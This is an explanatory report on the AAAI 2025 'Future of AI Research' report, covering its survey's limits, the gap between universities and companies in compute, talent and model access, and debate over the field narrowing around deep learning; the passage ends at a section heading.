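# The AAAI 2025 report on academia, diversity of research and geopolitics in AI

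## Who wrote the report and what its survey can show

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a nonprofit scientific society for people who study AI. It was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The society runs conferences, publishes their proceedings and a magazine, and awards grants. One of its stated goals is to guide research planners and funders on where the field is going. AAAI (2025) published the 17-chapter report *Future of AI Research* in March of that year. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was then finishing a term as the society's president, led the panel that wrote it.

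Most of the chapters cover technical topics or uses of AI. Three cover the conditions under which people do the research. "Diversity of AI Research Approaches" is about the variety of methods in the field, "Role of Academia" is about what universities contribute, and "Geopolitical Aspects & Implications of AI" is about competition between states.

Understanding all three requires a few terms. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on millions or billions of adjustable values, called parameters, which nobody sets by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on one example after another, adjusting the parameters each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network trained on huge amounts of text,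 mainly to predict what comes next.

Symbolic AI works with explicit rules, logic and search. Engineers use it, for example, to check chip designs for errors. Unlike an LLM, a sound symbolic method guarantees that its conclusion follows from the premises. Training a large network also takes a lot of compute, or processing power, which people count in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

### Why Rossi convened the panel, and how it worked

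Rossi's introduction describes several changes in the field. Research had come to depend on large amounts of specialised hardware, and more researchers were working at companies, where hardware is easier to get. The number of papers was growing faster than peer review could comfortably handle. Companies and countries were competing fiercely, which might restrict access to research results and infrastructure. Rossi (2025) repeated this list almost word for word for business readers in *The Presidential Panel 2025 on the Future of AI Research*. So the worries behind the chapters on academia and geopolitics were already among the reasons for having a panel.

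Meredith Ellison, AAAI's executive director, has given a plainer account. In an interview, Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), Ellison said that AI was a hot topic in the media again and that the moment seemed right to point out how much research remained to be done. Ellison and Rossi drew up possible topics and members together, then settled the main areas with the group. Rossi invited 24 experienced researchers. (Accounts that give the panel 25 members are counting Rossi.)

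The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online. The whole panel met in monthly calls, each chapter's team held additional calls, and everyone met in person for one full day in January 2025. Rossi announced the report at AAAI's annual conference in Philadelphia, where members also discussed it in public (AIhub, 2025). Much of the text is a little older than its publication date. The chapter on AI agents gives its time of writing as late 2024, and the chapter on factuality cites test scores from December 2024.

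Every chapter has the same five parts, which Smith (2025) listed in *Report on the future of AI research* when the report came out: main takeaways, context and history, current state and trends, research challenges, and community opinion, which gives survey results. The chapters are short, and those on diversity and academia are four pages each. The panel left out technical detail because it was writing for policymakers, funders and the press as well as for colleagues. The research challenges can be open questions rather than proposals. For example, the first one in the reasoning chapter is what reasoning is.

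A disclaimer after the introduction presents the findings as the opinions of the panel members, not of their institutions or companies. This matters for members whose employers sell AI. A recommendation in the report is also weaker evidence of an official position than a statement AAAI submits in its own name, such as its response to a US government request for information (AAAI, 2025). That response called for basic research funding to support many different lines of work.

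The Computing Community Consortium, which helps US computer scientists set research agendas, also published a report, *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, in July 2025 and called it a complement to AAAI's. According to that report, the consortium's task force held roundtables in February and March 2025, first with AAAI Fellows and then with other AI researchers. Agreement between the two reports is not fully independent because both drew on senior people from the same society.

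Members have gone on discussing the report in public, though not these chapters. AIhub, a website that explains AI research to a general audience, posted six of the panel's video discussions between December 2025 and July 2026:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI with human-level ability across many tasks, came first. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) has Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, all panel members, as the speakers.
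- Public perception of AI and AI reasoning followed within a week of each other in January, as AIhub's *AAAI2025* page records.
- Sustainability was the topic in February, in AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026).
- AI agents came in June. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, lists two speakers from outside the panel beside Michael Wooldridge of Oxford.
- Scientific integrity came in July, with Smith listing duplicate submissions and poor AI-generated papers among its subjects.

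A separate webinar series, Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025), includes a session on factuality. The July topic matches none of the 17 chapter titles. Ellison said in May 2026 that the report was "not finished" and that AAAI planned to add chapters, so the July discussion may belong to one of the planned chapters.

### Who was in the room

Of the 25 members, 21 list a university affiliation, including Peter Stone, who divides his time between the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI. The other four are Rossi at IBM, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, Hiroaki Kitano at Sony and Karen Myers at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute. Many of the members built their reputations in areas of AI that predate LLMs. Rodney Brooks is known for robots that act without a central model of the world, Eugene Freuder and Christian Bessiere for constraint solving (a symbolic method), and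 Wooldridge for systems of interacting agents. Researchers like these know what the field was like before neural networks became dominant, and they may also have a stake in the view that it should not depend on neural networks alone.

The panel's members are mostly affiliated with American organizations. Sixteen work at US universities, companies or institutes, six at European universities, and one each in Canada, South Korea and Japan. Fifteen additional contributors make the group somewhat broader, including researchers from India, Singapore and Spain and people from Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA.

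None of these 40 people lists an affiliation in China. That is a serious gap for a report with a chapter on geopolitics, since China is the main rival of the United States in AI. Nobody lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or Australia either. No contributor comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Google's two contributors worked on the hardware and AGI chapters.

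AAAI lists each of the 15 contributors under a particular chapter. Hardware, AGI and AI for social good have three each, agents and cognitive science have two each, and sustainability and research beyond the AI community have one each. The chapters on diversity, academia and geopolitics have none. This matters little for diversity and academia, since the panel is mostly senior professors who know universities and research methods at first hand. It matters more for geopolitics, because the panel consists of AI researchers and AAAI credits no specialist in international relations, trade or security with help on that chapter.

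### The survey

The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. Academia was the main affiliation of 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20%, Europe for 19% and other regions for about 8%.

Respondents chose the themes on which they wanted to give an opinion, which affects how to read every percentage in the report. For example, 31% of all respondents, or about 147 people, chose embodied AI, the study of AI systems with physical bodies such as robots. Of those, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

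If the 147 respondents were a random sample from a large population, the 95% margin of error for a result of 75% would be 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 147), or about 0.07. The true figure would then probably lie between 68% and 82%.

The same calculation works for other chapters. AAAI doesn't say how many people answered the questions on agents, but the percentages in that chapter (29.34, 68.86, 54.49 and so on) fit whole numbers of people out of 167. Most of the figures on ethics and safety fit 160 respondents, and those on reasoning fit 262, which is consistent with the chapter's statement that slightly over 55% answered questions on that theme.

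| Theme | People who answered | Share of the 475 | Margin on a 75% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 262 (inferred) | 55% | ±5 points |
| AI agents | 167 (inferred) | 35% | ±7 points |
| Ethics and safety | 160 (inferred) | 34% | ±7 points |
| Embodied AI | about 147 | 31% | ±7 points |

Random error is a smaller concern than bias from letting respondents choose which themes to answer. Suppose that exactly half of the 475 respondents thought embodiment important, and that 46.5% of these people chose the theme but only 15.5% of the others did. Then 31% of all respondents would answer and 75% of the answers would be favourable, matching the published figures even though opinion was evenly divided. The size of the real gap in response rates is unknown, but there probably was one, because 74% of those who answered on embodied AI called it at least somewhat relevant to their own research.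 The survey shows only that about 110 of the 475, or 23%, agreed and that 328 gave no opinion on the theme.

The embodied AI chapter, which Alan Mackworth chaired, includes a warning about this bias. But the factuality chapter attributes a view to over 75% of "the AAAI community", although the figure only covers survey respondents. The result most quoted in the news was that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as 76% of all 475 respondents, although respondents had chosen which themes to answer questions on. Fortune (2025) took it as a sign of what "a majority of academics in the field" believe, although academia was not the main affiliation of a third of respondents.

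People had already selected themselves once, by deciding whether to fill in the questionnaire. Rossi's introduction gives the number who responded but not the number who received it. For scale, Association Adviser puts attendance at AAAI's 2026 conference in Singapore at 10,000. People who decline a survey can differ from those who accept, and a survey that puts off people with one kind of view will undercount that view, however many others reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a panel member and former AAAI president, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take a different survey. He declined after reading the questions, many of which seemed to assume that AI threatens human existence.

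The figures for choice of theme cover all 475 respondents. More than half wanted to answer on reasoning and fewer than a third on embodied AI, which is decent evidence of what this group cares about. The opinions within a theme are best read as those of people with an interest in it, most of them academics. On some questions, that interest is also financial. About 58% of those who answered on ethics and safety saw a lack of resources for AI ethics research, and many of them presumably do that research. The same caution applies to professors' answers on whether universities need more money or compute.

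The sample is also too small to compare groups within it reliably. Corporate researchers made up 19% of it, or about 90 people. If a third of them chose a given theme, the margin of error on a 75% result among those 30 people would be about 15 points, so only a very large gap between company and university opinion would be detectable. The figure for Asia, about 95 people, does not separate China from Japan, India or South Korea. Opinions on the rivalry between the United States and China therefore come from a mostly North American group with an unknown number of Chinese respondents.

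## What universities can do when companies hold the compute and the talent

The following concerns about universities come from the introduction to AAAI's report and its chapter on ethics and safety, not from the "Role of Academia" chapter.

In the introduction, Rossi writes that researchers moving to companies raises questions about the role of academic AI research, keeping students and recruiting faculty. Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the ethics and safety chapter, think universities have a natural role in that area because they owe no duty to shareholders. But the leading models are so large and expensive that universities don't develop them. So Conitzer and Russell ask whether academics need much larger compute budgets, and whether partnerships with companies would help or create too large a conflict of interest. They also ask whether the problem is temporary, because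 scale might start to matter less, but they don't answer any of these questions.

Conitzer had been more definite a year earlier in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which sets out ten priorities for AI. Three of its four authors (Eric Horvitz, Conitzer and Peter Stone) then joined the AAAI panel. The paper recommends narrowing the gap between universities and companies in data, compute, tools and models, so that scholars and students can "participate fully in frontier research", meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It also recommends incentives and support to slow the loss of faculty and promising students to industry. The paper acknowledges that its recommendations are broad, and it names no sum, programme or payer.

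The report's list combines shortages that need different remedies. More chips would let a university train larger models, but they wouldn't help it match a company's salary offer, and neither chips nor higher salaries would give it access to a model that a company keeps closed.

### How companies took the lead

Until 2014, academia produced more notable machine learning models each year than industry did, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In 2023, industry produced 51 and academia produced 15.

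Cost explains much of the change. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to build its first transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. In 2023 it spent almost $200 million on compute for one model, Gemini Ultra. The brief compares the cost of such a model to a university's annual operating budget.

The newest count is even more lopsided. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, academia produced one, and the two jointly produced five. The numbers come from a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand, as it stood on 12 February 2026. Epoch AI found no notable models from academia in 2024. It includes a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracts many citations, among other criteria. Theorems and clever experiments on small networks don't qualify, so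 the count is strong evidence of who builds prominent systems but weak evidence of who has the ideas.

### Compute and the 79-year training run

The Stanford brief also lists purchases of H100s announced in 2024, when the H100 was Nvidia's best graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. The University of Texas at Austin said it would buy 600 and Princeton said it would buy 300, which put them among the best-equipped universities in the world. Meta announced in the same week as Princeton that it would buy 350,000.

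Most academics have far less computing power than Princeton. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

A university with 100 GPUs would need about 79 years to train a frontier model, assuming that the training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations and each GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together the GPUs perform 4 × 10^16 operations a second, so the run takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^16) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, and a year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds. With chips twice as fast, the run would still take about 40 years.

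| GPUs | Who had about that many | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Typical academic in the 2024 survey | 2,000 years |
| 100 | The university in the example | 79 years |
| 600 | UT Austin, from its 2024 purchase | 13 years |
| 100,000 | The company xAI, in one cluster in 2024 | 29 days |

(The table flatters the large cluster a little, since chips lose some speed when so many have to work together.)

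A training run of 10^26 operations is probably on the high side. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had used less than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models could have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models. But even a run of 10^25 operations would take the 100 GPUs eight years.

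Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which bears directly on Conitzer and Russell's question about scale. Universities have always had people with ideas about algorithms, but limited compute and company secrecy make it harder for them to benefit. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find a better algorithm by trying many, often at considerable size, and most attempts fail, so they need compute for more than the final training run. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to the AI Index, so universities can't simply adopt the improvements that companies have found.

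Some progress takes fewer resources. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Its developers achieved this by removing duplicates and poor material from the training data. Improving training data suits universities much better than competing on model size, although training a 32-billion-parameter model still takes more than four GPUs.

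Kaplan's disclosure is also a reason to distrust some published estimates of the gap. When a company doesn't report its training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. If the company has found a better algorithm, its model scores higher for the same compute, and the estimate is too high. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. The comparison between 600 GPUs and 350,000 is based on chip purchases, so it doesn't have this problem.

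Epoch AI estimates, though, that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The AI Index puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, of which Austin's 600 would be one part in 28,500. At least in a country that can buy chips freely, the obstacle is money, because a government could buy its universities ten times as many as Austin has with little effect on the market. Epoch AI expects that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, so waiting could make the purchase harder.

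### What public compute has delivered in the United States

The obvious remedy for a shortage of chips is public compute, meaning facilities that governments fund for researchers outside companies. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* called for shared hardware and software with long-term funding before the AAAI panel did its work.

The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). In its first two and a half years, its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators, with at least one in every state, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is still defining how a permanent resource will work. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, gives out computing time in tiers, from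 small requests that are approved quickly to large ones that reviewers compare. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, and its current award is due to end in 2027.

By late 2026, the country had a pilot with wide reach and a permanent version in preparation. The number of teams is a weak measure of success, since 900 teams would count the same whether each got a few chip-hours or thousands. The $35 million award is for running a shared service rather than training a rival to Gemini, but it is less than a fifth of what Google spent on compute for Gemini Ultra, which gives an idea of the scale of the government's effort.

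Public compute also tends to go to universities that are already strong. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the most research-intensive ones) made up about 71% of users of these national resources and took about three-quarters of the computing time.

Research money shows the same pattern. Allen and Taufer report that in the latest year of the Taulbee Survey, which covers departments that grant PhDs in computing, research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million at the 90th percentile but barely changed at the 10th and 25th. The figures cover 57 American departments and are not adjusted for inflation. NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the agency made about 20% fewer new grants, and applicants' success rate fell from 26% to 19%.

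The rules of a funding programme can make inequality between universities worse. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million competition for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A university with a grants office and a team already in place can meet such a deadline, but a professor with a heavy teaching load and no support staff probably can't. Universities don't all lack the same things, so a programme could help Stanford catch up with Google while leaving other universities further behind Stanford.

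### Where the people go

The best-known figure on talent is that about 70% of new AI PhDs go into industry. In 2011 they were equally likely to choose academia or industry, and Stanford HAI's brief puts industry's share at nearly 70% in 2020. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, gives around 70% as the share "today", and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a paper on changing research norms in AI, gives 70% as the share "now". The match with the 2020 figure suggests that these papers are repeating old data. If so, the figure predates ChatGPT and the hiring that followed it, and is poor evidence about graduates in 2026.

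Brain drain harms universities when departments lose the people who teach and supervise. Graduates taking jobs in industry is not a drain in itself, because training people for industry is one of the things universities are for. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that the number of AI faculty in universities has not risen significantly since 2006, while positions in industry have grown eightfold, so most graduates would go to companies even if every university filled every post it had. The brief's more relevant finding is that the net flow of talent from academia to industry doubled in recent years. In 2021, before the LLM boom, AI100, Stanford's long-running study of AI, noted that many academics were already decrying a "perceived brain drain".

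Pay is one reason companies hold the talent. The brief compares the average American computer science professor's pay of $113,000 a year with $335,000 for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. The comparison is loose because the company figure is total compensation and the professor figure covers every part of computer science. But no plausible correction for these differences would close the gap, and few universities could triple their salaries.

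Ambitious researchers also leave universities to get the compute their experiments need, so public compute might keep some of them. It would not keep those who leave for higher pay. Joint posts are a cheaper way to address the pay gap. Peter Stone, who is on the panel, for example, divides his time between the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI. A joint post keeps a teacher in the department, but it also creates the conflict of interest that Conitzer and Russell worry about.

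Arrangements like these are less effective at keeping students. One respondent to the AAAI survey complained, "My students graduate and do exactly the opposite of what the world needs". Researchers in neighbouring fields have the same concern about recruitment. *Where Does Academic Database Research Go From Here?* (2025) describes a panel that compared an expected NSF budget of $4 billion for 2026 with more than $100 billion of venture capital for AI in 2024. Most venture capital doesn't pay for research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research funding, but a student choosing a career sees both numbers. Not everyone there liked the framing, and one person wrote in feedback that the event was part of a "sorry tradition of needless negativity".

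### Access to the models themselves

A university with plenty of chips and a full faculty still couldn't look inside most leading models. Companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets users send inputs to the company's computers and get outputs back. An outside researcher can test how such a model behaves, but can't examine its parameters or check what was in its training data. According to the AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most expensive systems.

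*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats companies' hold on compute and talent as a problem of academic freedom. Professors are allowed to investigate frontier models, but a research group without industrial resources may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about them. The paper does not conclude that academics have a right to unlimited compute.

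Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial remedy because they let a small group study a model's internal workings directly, with far less compute than training takes. Open-weight releases without restrictions on use were the second most common type of release in 2025. But a finding about an open-weight model may not hold for a stronger closed model, where an error would matter most.

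The alternative is to ask the company for access, but the company may limit what outsiders can publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it a high level of access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

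That may be a good reason, and METR had secured the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is much better than silent editing. Still, readers of the assessment have to trust METR, because nobody outside can check the reasoning against the evidence, as academic science is supposed to allow. Anthropic has since described a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. More outsiders would then see the evidence, but the plan's value to science depends on what they are allowed to publish.

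On Conitzer and Russell's question about partnerships, the lesson is that the terms matter more than whether a university cooperates at all. A university that lets a company veto publication gives up the independence that was its reason for taking part. It gives up less independence if it only has to keep certain technical details secret and can say that it is doing so.

### Whether universities should leave the frontier to companies

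There is a respectable case that universities should leave training frontier models to companies and stop worrying about who holds the compute and the talent. The Computing Community Consortium calls industry and academic research complementary, with industry tending towards iterative or product-driven work and academics exploring ideas with a five- to ten-year outlook. In a post about a panel discussion, the Computing Community Consortium (2025) added that academia sometimes achieves unexpected breakthroughs with leaner teams than those of the large industry labs.

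The consortium speaks for academic computer scientists and uses the argument to ask for federal money, so the argument calls for some caution. The division of labour is also too simple. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence*, companies are over-represented at the major AI conferences, which would be surprising if they only improved products. The paper also cites studies in which industrial research concentrates on a limited number of tasks and methods.

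The objection is right about building models. According to Allen and Taufer's analysis of 2024 data, the median R1 university outside the states that NSF singles out for extra research support spends $14.9 million a year on computing research. The money spent on Gemini Ultra's compute alone would have paid for a year of that research at 13 such universities. It would be strange to spend that money on one model that companies would soon overtake.

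A company has an interest in finding that its own model is safe and capable, and governments increasingly base policy on such findings. People without that interest need to be able to check them. METR does this work without being a university, but universities can add a supply of trained people and researchers who, where tenure and public funding protect them, can publish without anyone's permission.

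Academic independence is a weaker protection than it sounds, because a university laboratory that relies on company grants, cloud credits and API access is independent mainly in a formal sense. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. It also cites evidence that industry's dominance is already affecting what safety researchers investigate.

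The goal that Horvitz and colleagues set in 2024, to "participate fully in frontier research", is quite reasonable for universities if it means studying frontier models, but too ambitious if it means training them. Studying these models requires a few hundred GPUs that a group can count on, funding from outside the companies being studied, and access to the models on terms that allow publication. American policy has made some progress on the GPUs, but access still depends largely on what each company chooses to offer.

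## Whether AI research depends too much on one approach

In "Diversity of AI Research Approaches", diversity means variety in research methods, not in researchers' country, sex or background. The concern is that AI has come to rely on deep learning (neural networks with many layers), while other approaches to AI lose the people and money they need.

The field has changed its main method several times. In the 1950s researchers wrote programs that followed rules of logic, and in the 1980s they built expert systems, which stored human specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. The Computing Community Consortium counts statistical machine learning as the next stage. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the shift to deep learning to December 2012, when a network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

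*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) traces many of the main ideas to the 1950s and 1980s. Nobody could use them at scale until the 2010s, when there was enough data and GPUs, originally built for video games, turned out to suit neural networks.

### The argument for supporting several approaches

The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows which methods AI will need next.
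2. Money, students and publications now go mainly to deep learning.
3. A line of research that loses its people is slow and costly to revive.
4. Funders should therefore support several lines at once, including some that look unpromising.

These steps are a reconstruction from other parts of AAAI's report and from related work, not a summary of the "Diversity" chapter. On the uncertainty about future methods, David Jensen and eight colleagues write in the consortium's 2025 report that the successor to a dominant method is often obvious only in retrospect. On the dominance of deep learning, the chairs of the reasoning chapter in AAAI's report call formal reasoning "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. The claim that a neglected line of research is hard to revive has the least support. The closest is Jensen and colleagues' argument that interdisciplinary fields need dedicated institutes,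 funded long enough for collaborations to form and students to join.

The history of neural networks is the best evidence for the argument. According to Jensen and colleagues, governments funded decades of academic work on them as part of a deliberately mixed portfolio, without foreseeing their success. But the same history suggests that a line of research can recover quickly after a long period out of fashion, provided some people keep working on it. That supports continuing to fund small groups, which costs much less than funding every method equally.

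Klinger and colleagues give three reasons to want a variety of methods. If the dominant method has a serious defect, researchers need alternatives. Deep learning is also poorly suited to some uses, such as education, where data are scarcer, or medicine, where doctors need to know why a system gave its answer. And new methods often combine old ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, joined neural networks to traditional tree search, which works through possible sequences of moves.

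Individual researchers have little reason to provide this variety. Someone who keeps working on an unfashionable method gets fewer citations and job offers, while any benefit goes to everyone. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers crowd into the leading technology even though society would gain from keeping an alternative. This is the main reason for having public funders support that variety.

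It is harder to say what counts as an alternative. Jensen and colleagues propose six directions:

- neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods
- neuromorphic AI, which runs on hardware that imitates neurons
- embodied AI
- multi-agent AI, in which specialised programs work together
- human-centred AI, which aims at teams of people and machines
- quantum AI

Some of these approaches extend deep learning rather than compete with it. The consortium contrasted multi-agent AI with single large models, but just over a year later Anthropic had dozens of agents, all built on its language models, working together on one mathematical proof.

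Neurosymbolic AI is the research direction closest to the AAAI panel's own concerns. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) call it the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. Translating between neural networks and logic programs is difficult because a network spreads what it has learned across its parameters, while a logic program needs distinct symbols such as "patient" or "allergic to". Engineers have built hybrids that work for particular tasks, but according to Jensen and colleagues, nobody has found a general way to join the two.

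### What the survey respondents thought

Several results from AAAI's survey bear on this, but they come from different groups of people, because respondents chose their themes.

| Opinion | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI | 76% | Those who chose the AGI theme |
| Human-level reasoning needs at least 50% symbolic techniques | 61.8% | About 262 people who chose reasoning |
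| Integrating learning and reasoning is very important (6 or 7 out of 7) | 76.9% | The same group |
| Public perceptions of AI do not match reality | 79% | Those who chose the theme of perception |
| Hype drives the directions of AI research | 74% | Only those who said the mismatch hinders research |

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the 76% result is about scaling up existing systems. Someone could think that more chips and data won't be enough and still expect neural networks to succeed with better training methods. This has looked like a good position since 2025. Kaplan reported that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities, and those algorithms train neural networks.

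Respondents were more divided on symbolic techniques than the result makes it look. Of those who answered, 24.8% put the minimum share of symbolic techniques at 75% or more, 37% put it at 50% or more but below 75%, and the remaining 38.2% put it at 25% or below. What counts as half a system is also unclear. It could mean half of the code, the computing time or the credit for a correct answer, so people who agreed on a design could still give different percentages.

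The same respondents also chose which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. Only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness, and only 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver. Many respondents apparently think symbolic techniques would help machines reason but don't think reasoning has to be symbolic. The 76.9% figure for integration fits this view and is the survey's clearest sign of support for research that combines methods.

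According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 90% said the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, and 74% of those said hype was driving research directions. If the 90% covers everyone who answered on the theme, then 67% of them (0.90 × 0.74) said hype was driving research directions. If it covers only the 79% who saw a mismatch, the share is 53%.

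This is researchers' opinion of what motivates their colleagues, which is weaker evidence than a record of what those colleagues study. The 79% figure also doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI. Henry Kautz, who chaired the factuality chapter, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because perception lags a year or two behind the technology.

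### Whether research has become narrower

Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI research directly. They collected 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those on AI, and used a statistical model to sort the words in the abstracts into topics. They then calculated diversity in several ways, including the Rao–Stirling index, which adds up *pᵢ* × *pⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ* for every pair of different topics. Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the topics' shares of research, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, based on how rarely they occur in the same paper.

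Suppose a field has two topics at a distance of 1. If each has half of the research, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, counting the pair in both orders. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the index drops to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, even though researchers still work on both topics.

Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, both on this index and on a simpler measure of balance. So the arrival of deep learning at first made AI research more varied, as people tried it on new problems. The share of topics associated with symbolic techniques fell over the period. The study is decent evidence that variety stopped growing but weaker evidence that it declined, and its data end before ChatGPT's release.

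A newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared about 440,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025. The researchers recorded how often each paper used each scientific term, then calculated the average distance between papers in 100,000 random pairs for each year. A distance of 0 means identical use of terms and 1 means no shared terms. Two random papers have little in common, so typical values are around 0.98.

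Over the decade, average dissimilarity fell by 0.016 in computer science and hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The fall is small in absolute terms, but if computer science started at 0.98, the gap between its average and complete dissimilarity grew by 80%, from 0.02 to 0.036. The average was already falling before ChatGPT, by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022, and then fell more slowly, by about 0.0011 a year. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to computer science concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. "Deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st among the field's most common terms.

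This doesn't establish that AI research itself has become narrower. If AI papers grew from 30% to 60% of computer science, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%. The average distance between papers would probably fall even if AI research stayed as varied as before. Shared vocabulary also makes papers look more similar, since a paper on logic may now mention language models in its introduction.

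Both studies also measure shares or averages, and the field has grown greatly. A method whose share of papers drops from 20% to 5% while the field grows tenfold still has two and a half times as many papers as before. The survival of a line of research depends more on how many people know it than on their share of the field, and neither study measures how many do.

### Whether companies are responsible

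Klinger and colleagues found that, in samples of equal size, papers involving companies were less varied than other papers on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, and did relatively little on symbolic techniques, health or ethics. The evidence for a difference in variety was weaker when the researchers compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. Being a company then had a statistically significant effect on only three of nine versions of the measures.

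Companies also accounted for only about 10% of participation in AI papers, which is too little to make the field narrow by themselves, but they might do so through influence. Papers involving a company received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after adjustment for year and topic. *Towards Industrial Convergence* adds that mixed teams of company and university researchers lean towards companies' practices and are more successful than others, though purely academic papers remain distinct and make up most of the literature. These findings don't show that companies changed what professors study, because companies may choose partners who were already working on deep learning. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for cause.

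Other explanations have little to do with companies. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations in the study, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are rough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits a public funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, with making shared tests the norm in AI and so encouraging the move from symbolic methods to machine learning. In these tests, researchers train systems on one set of examples and rank them by their scores on another. That suits a method whose scores rise reliably with more data and compute.

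Pressure to publish also pushes researchers toward one approach. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites work by Koch and Peterson on how rival methods of machine learning faded after about 2014. When high-status publication requires a record score, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". A university department with no company money would face the same incentive. Companies have probably strengthened the trend, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as its main cause.

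### The objection from success, and the proofs of 2026

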